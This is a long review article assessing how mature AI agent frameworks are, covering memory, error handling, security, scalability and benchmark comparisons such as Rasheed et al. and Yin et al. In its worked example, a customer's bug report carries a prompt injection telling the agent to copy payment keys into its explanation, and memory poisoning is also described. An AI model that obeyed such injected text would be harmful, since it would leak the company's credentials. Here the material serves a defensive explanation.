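# How mature are AI agent frameworks? Memory, error handling, security and scalability in real-world software engineering

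## What an agent framework does and what maturity would require

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until a task ends. An agent framework is a library for building agents. It supplies this loop, connections to outside tools, memory and coordination between agents, which developers would otherwise write themselves. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GitHub has more than 100 open-source agent frameworks and that over 80% of developers have trouble finding the one that suits their needs.

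Several reviews hold that many agent frameworks are not mature enough for dependable industrial use, especially in software engineering, because of weaknesses in memory, error handling, security, privacy and scalability. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition of maturity, which here means how far a company can rely on a framework in production. Only tested behavior can show that, since a framework may list a memory module among its features and still lose a fact that a task depends on.

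### From a single model call to a loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. Providers count and price that text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at one call. The model keeps nothing between calls, so if the tenth call depends on something from the second, other software has to include it in the text of the tenth.

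A model also cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It can return a tool call, a structured request such as "run the test suite", which the surrounding software must carry out. *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025) describes this loop in LangChain, one of the earliest frameworks. The developer selects a model and gives it a prompt and some tools. The framework then sends a request to the model. If the reply contains tool calls, the framework executes them, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. If the reply is a final answer, the framework returns it and stops.

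*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes the loop more formally. An agent has five parts: a policy π, which is the language model; a memory M; a set of tools T; a set of checkers V; and an environment E, such as a code repository. At step t, the agent takes an observation oₜ from E, fetches relevant memory mₜ from M, and draws a proposed action from π(· | oₜ, mₜ). The checkers must validate the proposal before a tool executes it. Execution changes E, and the agent updates M for step t + 1.

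Because the model draws its output from a probability distribution, the same bug report can lead to different edits on different runs, and one good run is weak evidence about the next. LangChain's basic loop doesn't include the checkers, so the framework runs whatever the model requests unless the developer adds a step between the request and its execution.

Before frameworks existed, developers built the parts that support an agent by hand. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) mentions state management, communication protocols and orchestration, which determines which agent or step runs next, what input it gets and when to stop. A framework packages these parts and gives developers points where they can intervene. For example, LangChain has ready-made hooks that hold a sensitive tool call until a person approves it, condense old messages when the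 conversation nears the context limit, and remove email addresses and phone numbers before text reaches the model.

A framework is rarely the whole product. Engineers call the code around the model in an agent product its harness, and a harness may or may not use a framework. The distinction between the two has blurred, though. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes a library that gives developers the same tools, agent loop and context management that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses. When an agent fails, the fault may therefore lie in the model, the framework or the code its developers wrote themselves.

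### One bug, from report to proposed fix

Suppose a company runs online shops, and a customer reports being charged twice after pressing "Pay" twice. The framework starts a run, which is one attempt at a task, by sending the model the bug report, standing instructions and descriptions of five tools: search the code, read a file, edit a file, run the tests, propose a change. The model requests a search for "charge", and the framework runs it and returns forty matches. The model requests three files, then an edit that makes the payment code ignore a second click on the same order. The framework runs the tests at the model's request, and two fail. The model revises the edit, the tests pass, and it proposes the change, with a short explanation, to an engineer, who accepts or rejects it. The framework records every model call, tool call and result in a trace, which developers can later search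 to find the step that went wrong.

The task can be harder than this. The company may have turned down the same fix in March because it broke refunds. That isn't in the bug report, so the agent will propose the fix again unless the framework stored the reason and retrieves it now. Or the test database may be down, so every test fails and the agent blames its edit and rewrites working code. The customer's message might contain an instruction to copy the company's payment keys into the agent's explanation of the change. The framework may also have to handle 300 such reports a day.

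### Requirements that a test can check

To use the March decision later, an agent needs memory, which frameworks provide in two main ways. Accumulation memory puts earlier messages back into the prompt at each call. Retrieval memory stores text outside the prompt and fetches only the pieces that seem relevant. Either kind should keep the decision across runs, find it when another payment bug arrives, correct it once somebody repairs the refund code, and delete it when the company asks. An engineer can test each of these, for example by giving the agent a fact, running a hundred unrelated tasks and checking whether the agent still uses it. The engineer can then replace the fact and check whether the old version comes back. Deletion is probably the hardest to verify, because a framework that condenses old messages may leave a copy of the fact in a summary after removing the original.

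Error handling matters more as runs get longer. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the probability that a 40-step run finishes without an error is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. To handle errors in the other runs, the framework must first detect the failure, which in the example means distinguishing a dead database from a bad edit. It must also limit retries. Google's *Welcome to ADK 2.0* explains that developers using its Agent Development Kit (ADK) can cap them, for example at three attempts. Finally, the framework needs a rule for when to stop, such as on success or at a step or spending limit. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists cost limits among the controls in its kit.

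Last, a framework must be able to undo an agent's actions. Xu separates low-risk actions such as read-only queries from irreversible ones such as deployments and payments, which call for stronger checks or human confirmation before they run. An edit in a repository is easy to reverse, unlike an email to a customer. A practical test is to kill the server halfway through a run. A framework with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state, should resume from the last one without submitting the same change twice.

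The line about the payment keys is a prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Better models may make this mistake less often, but a framework still has to limit what the agent can reach and reveal when they do. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) tells developers to design on the assumption that such attempts will come. The SDK runs model-written code in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and is meant to keep credentials outside it, where that code cannot copy them.

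Stored memory widens the problem because an attacker can plant false content in it that affects later runs. This is called memory poisoning. LangChain's redaction of personal data relies on pattern matching, which works for phone numbers but will likely miss a customer identified by a description of their house. Much of this protection is also optional. Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni (2025) found in *Agentic AI Frameworks* that robust safeguards in most frameworks required outside logic or manual setup, so two companies using the same framework could have very different security.

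A framework scales if cost and delay stay acceptable as the number of tasks, users and agents grows. With accumulation memory, total input grows faster than the number of calls, because every call sends the earlier messages again. If the fixed instructions take p tokens and each step adds k more, n calls send np + kn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. With p = 3,000 and k = 2,000, 20 calls send 440,000 tokens and 40 calls send 1.68 million, nearly four times as many. Xu recommends caching and summarization to control this growth, though a summary may omit a detail the agent needs later. A fair test would run the agent on one bug, then 10, then 300 at once, and record the waiting time and the cost per accepted fix, including the cost of failed runs.

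### Five designs and a short lineage

Rasheed and colleagues sort frameworks into five designs:

- Single-agent: one agent plans, acts and observes the results by itself, as in LangChain.
- Role-based: several agents with assigned roles exchange messages. In CrewAI, one agent could write the fix and another review it.
- Hierarchical: a planning agent splits the task and passes the parts to agents below it, as in MetaGPT.
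- Modular: the developer assembles interchangeable components for planning, memory and tools, as in Mastra.
- Graph-based: the developer lays out the work as a graph, with agents or tasks as nodes and edges that fix what may follow what, as in LangGraph.

The classification covers 22 frameworks, of which 13 are role-based and only LangGraph is graph-based. The labels are imprecise. For example, BabyAGI, an early experiment in autonomous planning, counts as role-based in this scheme, but Wang and colleagues describe it as a single agent.

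LangChain, released in 2022, linked components in chains. According to Wang and colleagues, this design struggled with workflows that had to loop and keep track of their state. Fixing a bug is such a workflow (edit, test, edit again). The same company built LangGraph in response to this weakness. Wang and colleagues call LangGraph's structure a directed acyclic graph, which cannot be quite right, because a graph without cycles cannot contain a loop, and LangChain now uses LangGraph to run that loop.

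Other frameworks divided work among agents. Microsoft's AutoGen treated a task as a conversation between agents, CrewAI gave them roles and tasks within a "crew", and MetaGPT imitated the written procedures of a software company. The large AI labs then released their own developer kits. OpenAI's Agents SDK replaced Swarm, an earlier research project, in March 2025. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* highlights the kit's "handoffs", which let one agent pass work to another. The April 2026 version added a shell, file editing and sandboxes, which are most of what the bug-fixing agent needs.

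### Which frameworks are current in late 2026

Many studies of frameworks rest on data from 2025, and the field has changed since. Microsoft merged AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, its library for building agents into company software, into a successor called Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 on April 3, with graph-based workflows, checkpoints and human approval. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quoted the company as promising continued bug fixes and security patches for both older libraries. Microsoft committed to supporting Semantic Kernel for at least a year after the successor's general release, or until at least April 2027. But the project page of Microsoft's *AutoGen* now describes that library as "community managed", so companies that still use it should check who will fix future security holes.

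Google replaced the hierarchical engine in its Agent Development Kit (ADK) with a graph-based one in ADK 2.0, which reached general release for Python on May 19, 2026, for Go on June 30 and for TypeScript on August 21. Klopfenstein and Maddula (2026), in *ADK for Go 2.0*, explain that production agents have to branch, retry, wait for approval and loop, and that improvised code for these tasks soon becomes brittle. OpenAI changed course the fastest. It launched Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents, on October 6, 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing AgentKit*, 2025). On June 3, 2026, it gave notice that it was ending the product, with a shutdown date of November 30 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*).

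LangChain and LangGraph remain current. Both reached version 1.0 on October 22, 2025, with a promise of no breaking changes before 2.0. In November, *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) listed them as the company's open-source tools, along with Deep Agents, a newer tool for more complex work. CrewAI and MetaGPT both passed the activity checks that Rasheed and colleagues applied in July 2025.

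Of the 22 frameworks in that selection, Microsoft has since merged two into a successor, Google has rebuilt a third, and OpenAI had already replaced a fourth, Swarm, before the selection was made. The design that had only one representative in 2025 now underlies the main frameworks of LangChain, Microsoft and Google. A fault that researchers found in 2025 may be gone, but an upgrade can also introduce a new one. Google warns, for example, that leaving the old catch-all error handling in a tool will disable the new automatic retries for that step. The makers' pages, which describe the frameworks as ready for production, show that a feature exists but are poor evidence that it works.

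Better evidence comes in several kinds, each suited to a different question. Literature reviews and feature comparisons show what frameworks offer and where researchers see gaps, but they often rely on documentation. Controlled experiments, like the one in which Rasheed and colleagues ran all 22 frameworks on the same reasoning questions, hold the model fixed and so come closest to isolating what the framework contributes. However, answering school science questions is very different from fixing a payment bug. Bug reports and developer discussions show what breaks in real use, but not how often it breaks per run, and popular frameworks attract more complaints because more people use them. A security audit can prove that an attack is possible without showing how common it is. Only surveys, interviews and case reports show directly what companies run and tolerate, and their findings depend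 on who agrees to talk and what those people choose to measure.

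## What literature reviews and feature comparisons report

### Where the maturity claim comes from

In the discussion section of their April 2026 paper, Rasheed and colleagues write that limitations in memory, error handling, security and privacy protection, and scalable deployment "may help explain" why many frameworks still struggle to work reliably in industry. Their experiment supports only part of this claim. Some frameworks failed because their prompts grew without limit or because they kept retrying, which relates to memory and error handling. They did not test security or privacy and left both to future studies. For the full list of limitations, they cite a magazine column and a conceptual article.

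*Agentic AI Frameworks Under the Microscope* (Vaidhyanathan and Taibi, 2026) is a six-page column in *IEEE Software*, a magazine for software professionals. Its bibliographic record has no abstract, but two later papers describe its contents. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the column compares the architectural patterns, planning and reasoning mechanisms, and memory management of ten frameworks. They report that it finds the frameworks approach complex tasks in different ways, but many remain at an early stage of maturity. They class it as a comparison of architectures only, with no benchmark, performance metric or survey.

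Those criteria include memory but not error handling, security, privacy or deployment, though the column may well discuss these too. Comparing designs cannot establish how often a framework loses or leaks facts, so the column's conclusions on these points are the judgment of two experts.

The other description comes from *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026), the plan for a study of energy use. It takes ten candidates from the column's comparison: LangGraph, AutoGen, SmolAgents, Agno, Google ADK, CrewAI, MetaGPT, AgentGPT, Semantic Kernel and AutoGPT. It also cites the column for the statement that most frameworks are not yet mature enough for robust production use, although the column says "many". Neither paper gives a number or a threshold that a framework would have to meet. Vaidhyanathan co-wrote both, so the second statement is not independent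 support for the first.

Shany and colleagues needed to log tokens and energy for each task, so they excluded two frameworks from their study: CrewAI, because its internal tracing was insufficient, and MetaGPT, because its abstractions obscured state changes. An engineer looking for the step that broke a run would probably have the same problem.

Garg's conceptual article, *Designing the Mind* (2025), is less relevant to the question. It covers agent architectures in general, with applications from robotics to finance. Its abstract lists safety, value alignment, interpretability and governance as challenges, which overlap only loosely with memory, error handling, security and scalability. The abstract mentions no test of any framework.

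Many comparisons of frameworks, like the column, don't test them on tasks. Rasheed and colleagues sort 15 earlier comparisons, and researchers ran the frameworks on tasks and scored the results in only four of them. Of the other 11, five are literature surveys, three (including the column) compare architectures, and three draw on code repositories and developer discussions.

### What frameworks offered on paper in 2025

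Derouiche and colleagues published the most detailed feature comparison in August 2025. They rated memory in 11 frameworks based on official documentation and patterns they observed in implementations. They also compared guardrails, which are checks on what an agent takes in, produces or does. They accessed some of their web sources in May 2025, so the ratings below describe the frameworks as of about mid-2025.

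| Framework | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | Built-in guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Yes | Yes | Among the strongest |
| LangGraph | Yes | Not listed | Among the strongest |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Not listed | Among the strongest |
| Agno | Yes | Not listed | Among the strongest |
| CrewAI | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Google ADK | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| MetaGPT | Yes | Yes | Partial |
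| LlamaIndex | Yes | Yes | At specific stages only |
| Semantic Kernel | Yes | Yes | At specific stages only |
| PydanticAI | Not listed | Not listed | Not rated |
| SmolAgents | Not listed | Not listed | None |

By these ratings, AutoGen was the only framework with both memory across sessions and strong guardrails, and Microsoft has since merged it into a successor. A company that needed both would have had to add at least one itself if it used any of the other ten frameworks.

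Several of these ratings are weakly supported. MetaGPT gets credit for four of the five kinds of memory in the full comparison, although its approach is described only as "implicit memory" through agents' roles. Agno is in the top group for guardrails because of a trust layer that Derouiche and colleagues themselves call early-stage. The entry for OpenAI's SDK gives ConversationBufferMemory as its example, but that is a component of LangChain. LangGraph's blank for long-term memory was probably an oversight, because LangChain had announced that feature in October 2024.

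An engineer can't tell from even an accurate "yes" whether the framework would find the March decision when another payment bug arrives. A correct "no" is more useful because a company can conclude that it will have to build the missing part. SmolAgents, for example, omits guardrails by design to give developers more control.

Derouiche and colleagues also report a gap in interoperability, which matters to a company that runs its bug-fixing agent on one framework and its code reviewer on another. They compare five protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how an agent calls outside tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to each other after discovering what each can do from its "Agent Card". Most of the protocols send messages over ordinary web connections, but they define message meanings differently,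 so connected agents can still misinterpret each other's requests. Derouiche and colleagues find no established equivalent of the contracts that older web services used to declare their operations.

This is one of the gaps that have since narrowed. IBM's *2025*, an article on the year in open agent software, reports that Anthropic contributed MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which puts the protocol under open governance. It also covers work by the MCP and A2A projects on a single card that could describe either a tool or an agent. Shared governance makes a lasting standard more likely, but developers would still have to test whether agents from two frameworks can finish a task together.

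### What reviews of industrial use found

Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the maturity of working systems rather than the features of frameworks. For *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, they searched four databases in September 2025, screened 2,341 unique publications and kept 88 that described a concrete application, in settings such as power grids, factories and engineering design. They rated each system on the technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles (level 1) to operational use (level 9).

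Of the 88 systems, 14 (15.9%) were at levels 1 to 3, the research stage. Another 66 (75.0%) were at levels 4 to 6, which cover laboratory validation and demonstration. Only eight (9.1%) had reached levels 7 to 9, where deployment begins. The review excluded purely conceptual work, which partly explains the low share at the research stage, but the low share at levels 7 to 9 is harder to attribute to how the review selected systems. Henkel and colleagues conclude that teams can build laboratory demonstrators quickly but rarely take them into operation.

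They also counted 308 mentions of limitations in the 88 publications. The most common was limited generalization and real-world validity, with 44 mentions. Others included hallucination and instability (33), poor or scarce data (33), computing cost and delay (29), misuse of tools and output that would not execute (17), and privacy and security risks (16). Memory and error recovery are not among the eight most common themes. This suggests that people who build industrial agents describe their problems differently from people who compare frameworks. It doesn't refute the maturity claim, because reviewers could have classified a forgotten fact as instability. Privacy and security may rank low because a laboratory prototype has no attackers and holds no customer data.

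On error handling, only 30 of the 88 publications (34.1%) gave evidence that the system could cope with disturbances, and most did not show that it kept working when a component failed. The share was similar in an earlier review of conventional industrial agents, most of which predate language models. Poor fault tolerance is therefore an old weakness of agent systems, and better models may not remove it.

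Factories don't represent software companies well, though, and many of these systems may not use a framework at all. In *Assistance to Autonomy*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) reviewed agents across the software life cycle, from planning to maintenance. They used language-model agents to screen out irrelevant records, which narrowed more than 1,600 to 92 studies. When they checked 100 of the exclusions by hand, they found one mistake. Only 13 of the studies took place in an industrial context. The other 79 were academic proofs of concept, evaluated on benchmarks or in controlled settings.

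The studies are concentrated in testing, maintenance, deployment and coding, and the industrial ones are most common in testing. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute this to verifiable output. An agent that writes a test or repairs a program gets objective feedback from the compiler and the test suite, so it can revise its work without waiting for a person, while an agent that drafts requirements gets no such feedback. In the most common design, separate agents plan, execute and review, and the reviewer provides the feedback by running the result. The challenges that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues list from industrial use include non-determinism, information overload, hallucination and scalability. Companies mostly respond by restricting agents to actions whose results they can check.

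If success depends on whether software can check the output, the same framework could be reliable for one task and unreliable for another, so any claim that a framework is mature or immature has to specify the task. In the double-charge example, the test suite can confirm that a second click no longer charges the customer, but it can confirm that the fix respects a business decision from March only if somebody has written a test for that decision.

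A smaller review, *A Systematic Literature Review of Large Language Model-based Agentic Systems* (Kobiljski, Ciric Lalic et al., 2026), reports similar findings on deployment. It found 16 journal articles that applied agents in specific industries. Thirteen described an implementation and three described a concept, and proofs of concept predominated. LangChain appeared in four studies, CrewAI in three, and LangGraph and AutoGen in two each. None used an enterprise platform such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, although the search terms included the names of several.

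Reviews of journals and conference papers will undercount deployment, because a company that runs an agent on a commercial platform has little reason to write a journal article about it. Practitioners are more likely to give talks, and Esposito, Capuano and colleagues (2026) have analyzed 138 of them. MultiQoS, a software vendor, says CrewAI ran nearly two billion agent executions in 2025. If that is even roughly right, production use is far wider than the 13 studies suggest. However, an execution count doesn't include a success rate, and people may use a framework heavily even if it often fails, as long as the failures do little harm.

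The reviews also draw on publications about older models. In the industrial review, 80 of the 88 publications date from 2024 or 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Complaints about hallucination are likely to become outdated sooner than those about integration or fault tolerance, which depend more on the software around the model.

### Scales that measure different kinds of maturity

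Technology readiness tracks where a system has run. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Real-World*, propose a scale for something else, namely how much an industry agent can do. Each of its five levels requires more from memory, planning and tool use. The requirements for memory show how the scale works:

- Level 1, process execution: the agent remembers only what is in the context window and follows a fixed, linear plan. It forgets the bug once the task ends.
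- Level 2, interactive problem-solving: the agent can look things up in an outside source. It finds the March decision if a person has recorded it there.
- Level 3, end-to-end work: the agent learns from its own history. It records why the earlier fix failed and applies the lesson to the next payment bug.
- Level 4, collaboration: several agents share a memory, so the reviewing agent also knows about the refund problem.
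- Level 5, adaptive social system: groups of agents build up memory across generations and set their own goals.

The scale helps describe what a job needs, but a higher level does not mean a more dependable agent. Judged by tested behavior, a level 2 agent that always retrieves the right document is more mature than a level 4 agent that sometimes shares a false memory with other agents. Higher levels can also add risk, because shared memory can spread a poisoned entry from one agent to the rest.

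Buyers' guides use an even looser standard. *Agentic Framework Solutions*, an online guide, recommends CrewAI for its fast-growing community and fit with business uses. Under production readiness, it lists the product as generally available, alongside entries for GitHub stars and funding. It also notes that CrewAI has been tested less than LangGraph in complex scenarios, which matters more for dependability than the other points.

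A framework can therefore be generally available and widely used, support a level 3 agent, and still have no published test of recovery from a crash. Two authors may disagree about whether frameworks are mature because they use different scales.

### How much of this rests on measurement

The literature looks stronger than it is because reviews repeat the same sources. Rasheed et al., Kobiljski et al. and Alvanakis Apostolou et al. all cite a 2025 survey by Bandi et al., which itself synthesizes 143 studies. Agreement among reviews that share sources is weaker evidence than agreement among separate experiments.

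Comparisons also go out of date, so Shany and colleagues fix the exact version of each framework on April 11, 2026, and will repeat the analysis on a stable release at least three to four months later. Their paper is a registered report, which means they publish their method before they have results. They plan to run 20 tasks on five frameworks, with five trials on each of three machines, for 1,500 observations. They will also count the code comments in which a framework's developers admit to shortcuts or known deficiencies. Feature lists leave out this evidence, but a team that documents its shortcuts honestly could look worse than one that hides them.

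These works make 11 main claims about gaps, not counting the limitations that reviewers compiled from other people's papers. Rasheed and colleagues ran the frameworks in an experiment that supports two of the claims, on memory and error handling. Three more are based on counts of publications, so they measure only what researchers publish: few industrial systems have reached deployment, few software studies took place in industry, and most applied systems are proofs of concept. Another three, on uneven memory support, guardrails that need extra work and incompatible protocols, come mainly from documentation and specifications.

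The remaining three claims concern security, privacy and scalable deployment, and this group of works supports them only with citations and expert judgment. More recent surveys have not supplied the missing evidence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) argues that agents' capabilities are improving faster than the methods for constraining and auditing them, and it lists privacy-preserving memory as an open problem. Its classification of failures and its framework for managing them have not yet been validated in practice.

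## Experiments that run the same tasks through different frameworks

### What holding the model fixed can show

A feature table can't tell an engineer which of two frameworks would fix more bugs. An experiment can, if researchers give both frameworks the same model, prompts and tasks and attribute the remaining difference to the frameworks. It helps to think of each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + framework effect + pairing effect + noise

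The pairing effect is how much better or worse a framework does with one particular model than the other terms predict. Noise is the variation between identical runs. Researchers who test only one model can't separate the framework effect from the pairing effect, and if they run each framework only once, they can't separate either from noise. To learn whether any framework helps, and not only how the frameworks rank, they also need a control in which the model does the tasks without one.

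Researchers must also connect every framework to the test equally well. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the test) and 73.4% with the full one.

### Twenty-two frameworks on school-level questions

Rasheed and colleagues tested 22 frameworks, while the earlier benchmark comparisons they list covered at most seven. They gave every framework OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set the randomness of its output to zero, and built the same two agents in each. One agent reasoned step by step to an answer, and the other checked it. Both had a web search tool. They chose two agents after a pilot because a single agent would not have tested coordination, and four took much more time and money.

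The questions came from three benchmarks. BBH (Big-Bench Hard) has 27 kinds of reasoning puzzles, such as Boolean logic and causal judgment. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, and ARC has multiple-choice questions from school science exams.

| Framework | BBH (%) | GSM8K (%) | ARC (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 leading frameworks (range) | 89.2–91.1 | 44.2–44.6 | 89.6–92.7 | 74.6–75.9 |
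| CrewAI | 78.9 | 42.8 | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| MetaGPT | 72.8 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 54.8 |
| AutoGen | 24.1 | 4.6 | 90.9 | 39.9 |
| PraisonAI | 20.3 | 4.7 | 86.5 | 37.2 |
| Agency-Swarm | 34.6 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 33.2 |
| TaskWeaver | 13.9 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 13.5 |
| Mastra | Not finished | 32.5 | 90.8 | – |
| Upsonic | Not finished | 43.3 | 67.6 | – |
| Camel | Not finished | Not finished | 8.8 | – |

The leading group includes LangChain, LangGraph, Google ADK, Semantic Kernel and OpenAI's Agents SDK, but also BabyAGI and Swarm. The group covers four of the five designs in the researchers' classification, and all 13 frameworks are within 1.4 points of each other on average.

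The worst failures came mainly from how the frameworks handled memory and retries, rather than from reasoning. Camel built up more memory than the model's context window could hold, then repeatedly shortened and split it to fit, which produced a huge number of calls and almost no answers. The researchers stopped it after about 11 days on BBH and another three days on GSM8K. Upsonic often failed to extract an answer in the expected format, so it called the model again until the format matched, adding earlier prompts and outputs to each call. It cost $1,434.20 in one day before the researchers stopped the BBH run.

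AutoGen's and Mastra's agents sent each other so many messages that they exhausted the account's OpenAI API quota. AutoGen's 4.6% on GSM8K may therefore partly reflect when the quota ran out, since it scored 90.9% on ARC with the same model. Rasheed and colleagues attribute AutoGen's failure to prompts that grew with each exchange, but its logged tokens per task are no higher than those of the leading frameworks. This explanation could still be right, because their pipeline didn't record tokens for failed tasks.

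No specific cause is given for the low scores of TaskWeaver, Agency-Swarm and PraisonAI. An old version, a bad adapter or a real weakness in the framework could each produce such a result.

### Checking the arithmetic

Some of the paper's figures can't be right, most importantly those for mathematics. All 13 leading frameworks scored between 44.21% and 44.57% on GSM8K. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that frameworks inherit the model's weakness in multi-step calculation. But they also report that GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and GPT-4, a far older model, scored 92% on GSM8K in OpenAI's 2023 tests. The model had probably also seen the questions before. MetaGPT's log records 6,523,929 tokens at 873 per question, which works out to 7,473 questions, exactly the size of GSM8K's public training set.

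The best and worst of the 13 scores are 0.36 points apart, or 27 questions out of 7,473. A shared model could explain why the scores are so close, but not why they are so low. A fault in the common prompts, answer format or scoring script would explain both, because it would affect every framework alike. MetaGPT's score of zero also suggests such a fault, since agents that answer 92% of science questions correctly should get at least a few arithmetic problems right. Running GPT-5.2 through the same pipeline without a framework would have tested this. The study had no such control, but its logs are public, so other researchers could rescore the answers.

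The token and request counts have problems too. The paper reports 83,196 output tokens for 685,443 requests, or about 0.12 tokens per request, although every reply contains at least one token and the agents had instructions to reason step by step. The number of requests is also too low for the three runs per task that the paper describes, since 16,495 tasks × 22 frameworks × 2 agents × 3 runs would need about 2.2 million. Even with the unfinished runs removed, 685,443 is close to what a single pass would need.

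Upsonic's bill doesn't match its token count either. The paper reports 4.78 million tokens for $1,434.20, or $300 per million. In the paper's cost table, AutoGPT's BBH run used 7.76 million tokens for $13.90, or $1.79 per million. At that price, Upsonic's tokens would have cost between $8 and $9. The true count was probably near 4.78 billion, which would make the price $0.30 per million, almost the same as the study's average of $0.29 ($3,154.30 for 10.861 billion tokens). That average is lower than AutoGPT's $1.79, perhaps because OpenAI charges less for input that its servers have recently processed.

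If the larger count is right, one framework used 44% of all tokens in a study of 22. The study cost $2,016 in total. The runs in the cost table account for about $582 of that, and even after adding the day when Upsonic's costs were unusually high, over $1,100 remains that the paper doesn't break down. The paper's typical cost of 0.14 to 0.18 cents per task therefore covers only tasks that went well, and a company would also have to pay for those that didn't.

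The paper also contains smaller errors. It gives the size of the leading group as 12 frameworks, but its table and its list of names both include 13. The abstract reports LangGraph's scores (89.80% on BBH, 44.35% on GSM8K and 89.56% on ARC) as the averages of the 19 frameworks that finished everything. The actual averages are about 74.6%, 35.5% and 83.9%.

The paper's statistical test of role-based frameworks also supports less than the researchers claim. Its significant result (F(2,33) = 16.61) shows that scores differed between the three benchmarks, but the researchers take it as evidence that the frameworks differ from each other. The first number in parentheses is the degrees of freedom between groups, and a value of 2 means that the test compared three groups, which were the benchmarks. The low GSM8K scores would produce such a result even if every framework were identical.

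These checks show that the conclusion about mathematics is unsupported and that the cost data are too incomplete to rank frameworks. The BBH and ARC results are more reliable. On questions that GPT-5.2 mostly gets right, switching among 13 working frameworks changed scores by about 3 points at most. Camel's 11 days and Upsonic's bill were observed directly, so they are still evidence that some popular frameworks could run out of control on simple questions. How often this happens is unknown, and the maintainers may have fixed it since.

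### Seven frameworks on programming tasks

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used tasks closer to an engineer's work. It tested seven frameworks, none of which is among the 22 above. All seven ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, with their default tools and a limit of 100 steps.

For software development, the agents wrote programs from 1,200 short descriptions. An automatic script scored each program's completeness, executability and consistency from 0 to 1 and multiplied the three scores. For vulnerability detection, the agents looked for known flaws in 115 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. For program repair, they had to fix 300 real GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite, and a fix counted only if it passed the project's tests.

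Each cell below gives the score, average steps per task, total tokens and total cost. SE-Agent makes three attempts and learns from the earlier ones. The table shows its first attempt.

| Framework | Software development | Vulnerability detection | Program repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 0.47; 81 steps; 1,291M; $40 | 59%; 11 steps; 199M; $21 | 49%; 69 steps; 668M; $54 |
| SE-Agent | 0.46; 44 steps; 449M; $43 | 72%; 1 step; 0.5M; $0.29 | 47%; 52 steps; 333M; $28 |
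| GPTswarm | 0.45; 7 steps; 8M; $13 | 78%; 1 step; 0.4M; $0.67 | 5%; 3 steps; 0.5M; $2 |
| Trae | 0.40; 28 steps; 55M; $49 | 62%; 9 steps; 2.4M; $2 | 51%; 78 steps; 18M; $16 |
| SWE-agent | 0.39; 27 steps; 373M; $30 | 76%; 10 steps; 4.4M; $1 | 53%; 67 steps; 496M; $42 |
| AgentOrchestra | 0.36; 40 steps; 403M; $292 | 44%; 47 steps; 38M; $14 | 3%; 47 steps; 102M; $64 |
| OWL | 0.36; 20 steps; 46M; $21 | 57%; 8 steps; 3.3M; $2 | 10%; 65 steps; 7M; $2 |

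On program repair, scores with the same model range from 3% to 53%. Most of this spread arises because AgentOrchestra, OWL and GPTswarm had no tool for producing a patch, the file that lists which lines to change, so they often wrote patches in an invalid format. The four frameworks with suitable tools scored 47% to 53%. With 300 issues and a score near 50%, chance alone gives each result a margin of about 6 points either way, so the experiment can't reliably rank these four.

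A missing tool is a real defect, and a company that chose GPTswarm for repairs would suffer from it. But it is cheap to fix and says little about how well the framework organizes an agent's work. GPTswarm in fact had the best score on vulnerability detection. (Its printed total of 80 contracts is an error, as the column adds up to 90.)

More attempts didn't always help. SE-Agent's repair rate rose from 47% to 54% by its third attempt, while its software development score fell from 0.46 to 0.15, mainly because fewer of the programs would run.

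The tests for the other two tasks are weaker. All 115 contracts contain a flaw, so the score doesn't measure how often a framework would flag a safe contract. The development score doesn't check whether a program does what the customer wanted, and OpenHands came first with programs that always ran but scored only 0.60 for completeness. Some of the costs are also doubtful. At the prices in the paper, OpenHands' 30.5 million output tokens for software development alone would cost about $52, more than its stated total of $39.98. AgentOrchestra's stated cost of $292 is higher than the $251 its tokens would cost without any discount.

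### Recent models in several coding harnesses

In 2026, researchers turned from general frameworks to coding harnesses, the finished products in which developers use these models. Their experiments use newer models and harder tasks, and some vary the model as well as the harness.

Liu and Han ran the best-controlled of these experiments, because they measured noise directly. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, using three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest issues, rerunning an unchanged setup changed whether the model passed or failed on a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13% of outcomes, and swapping the model changed 26%.

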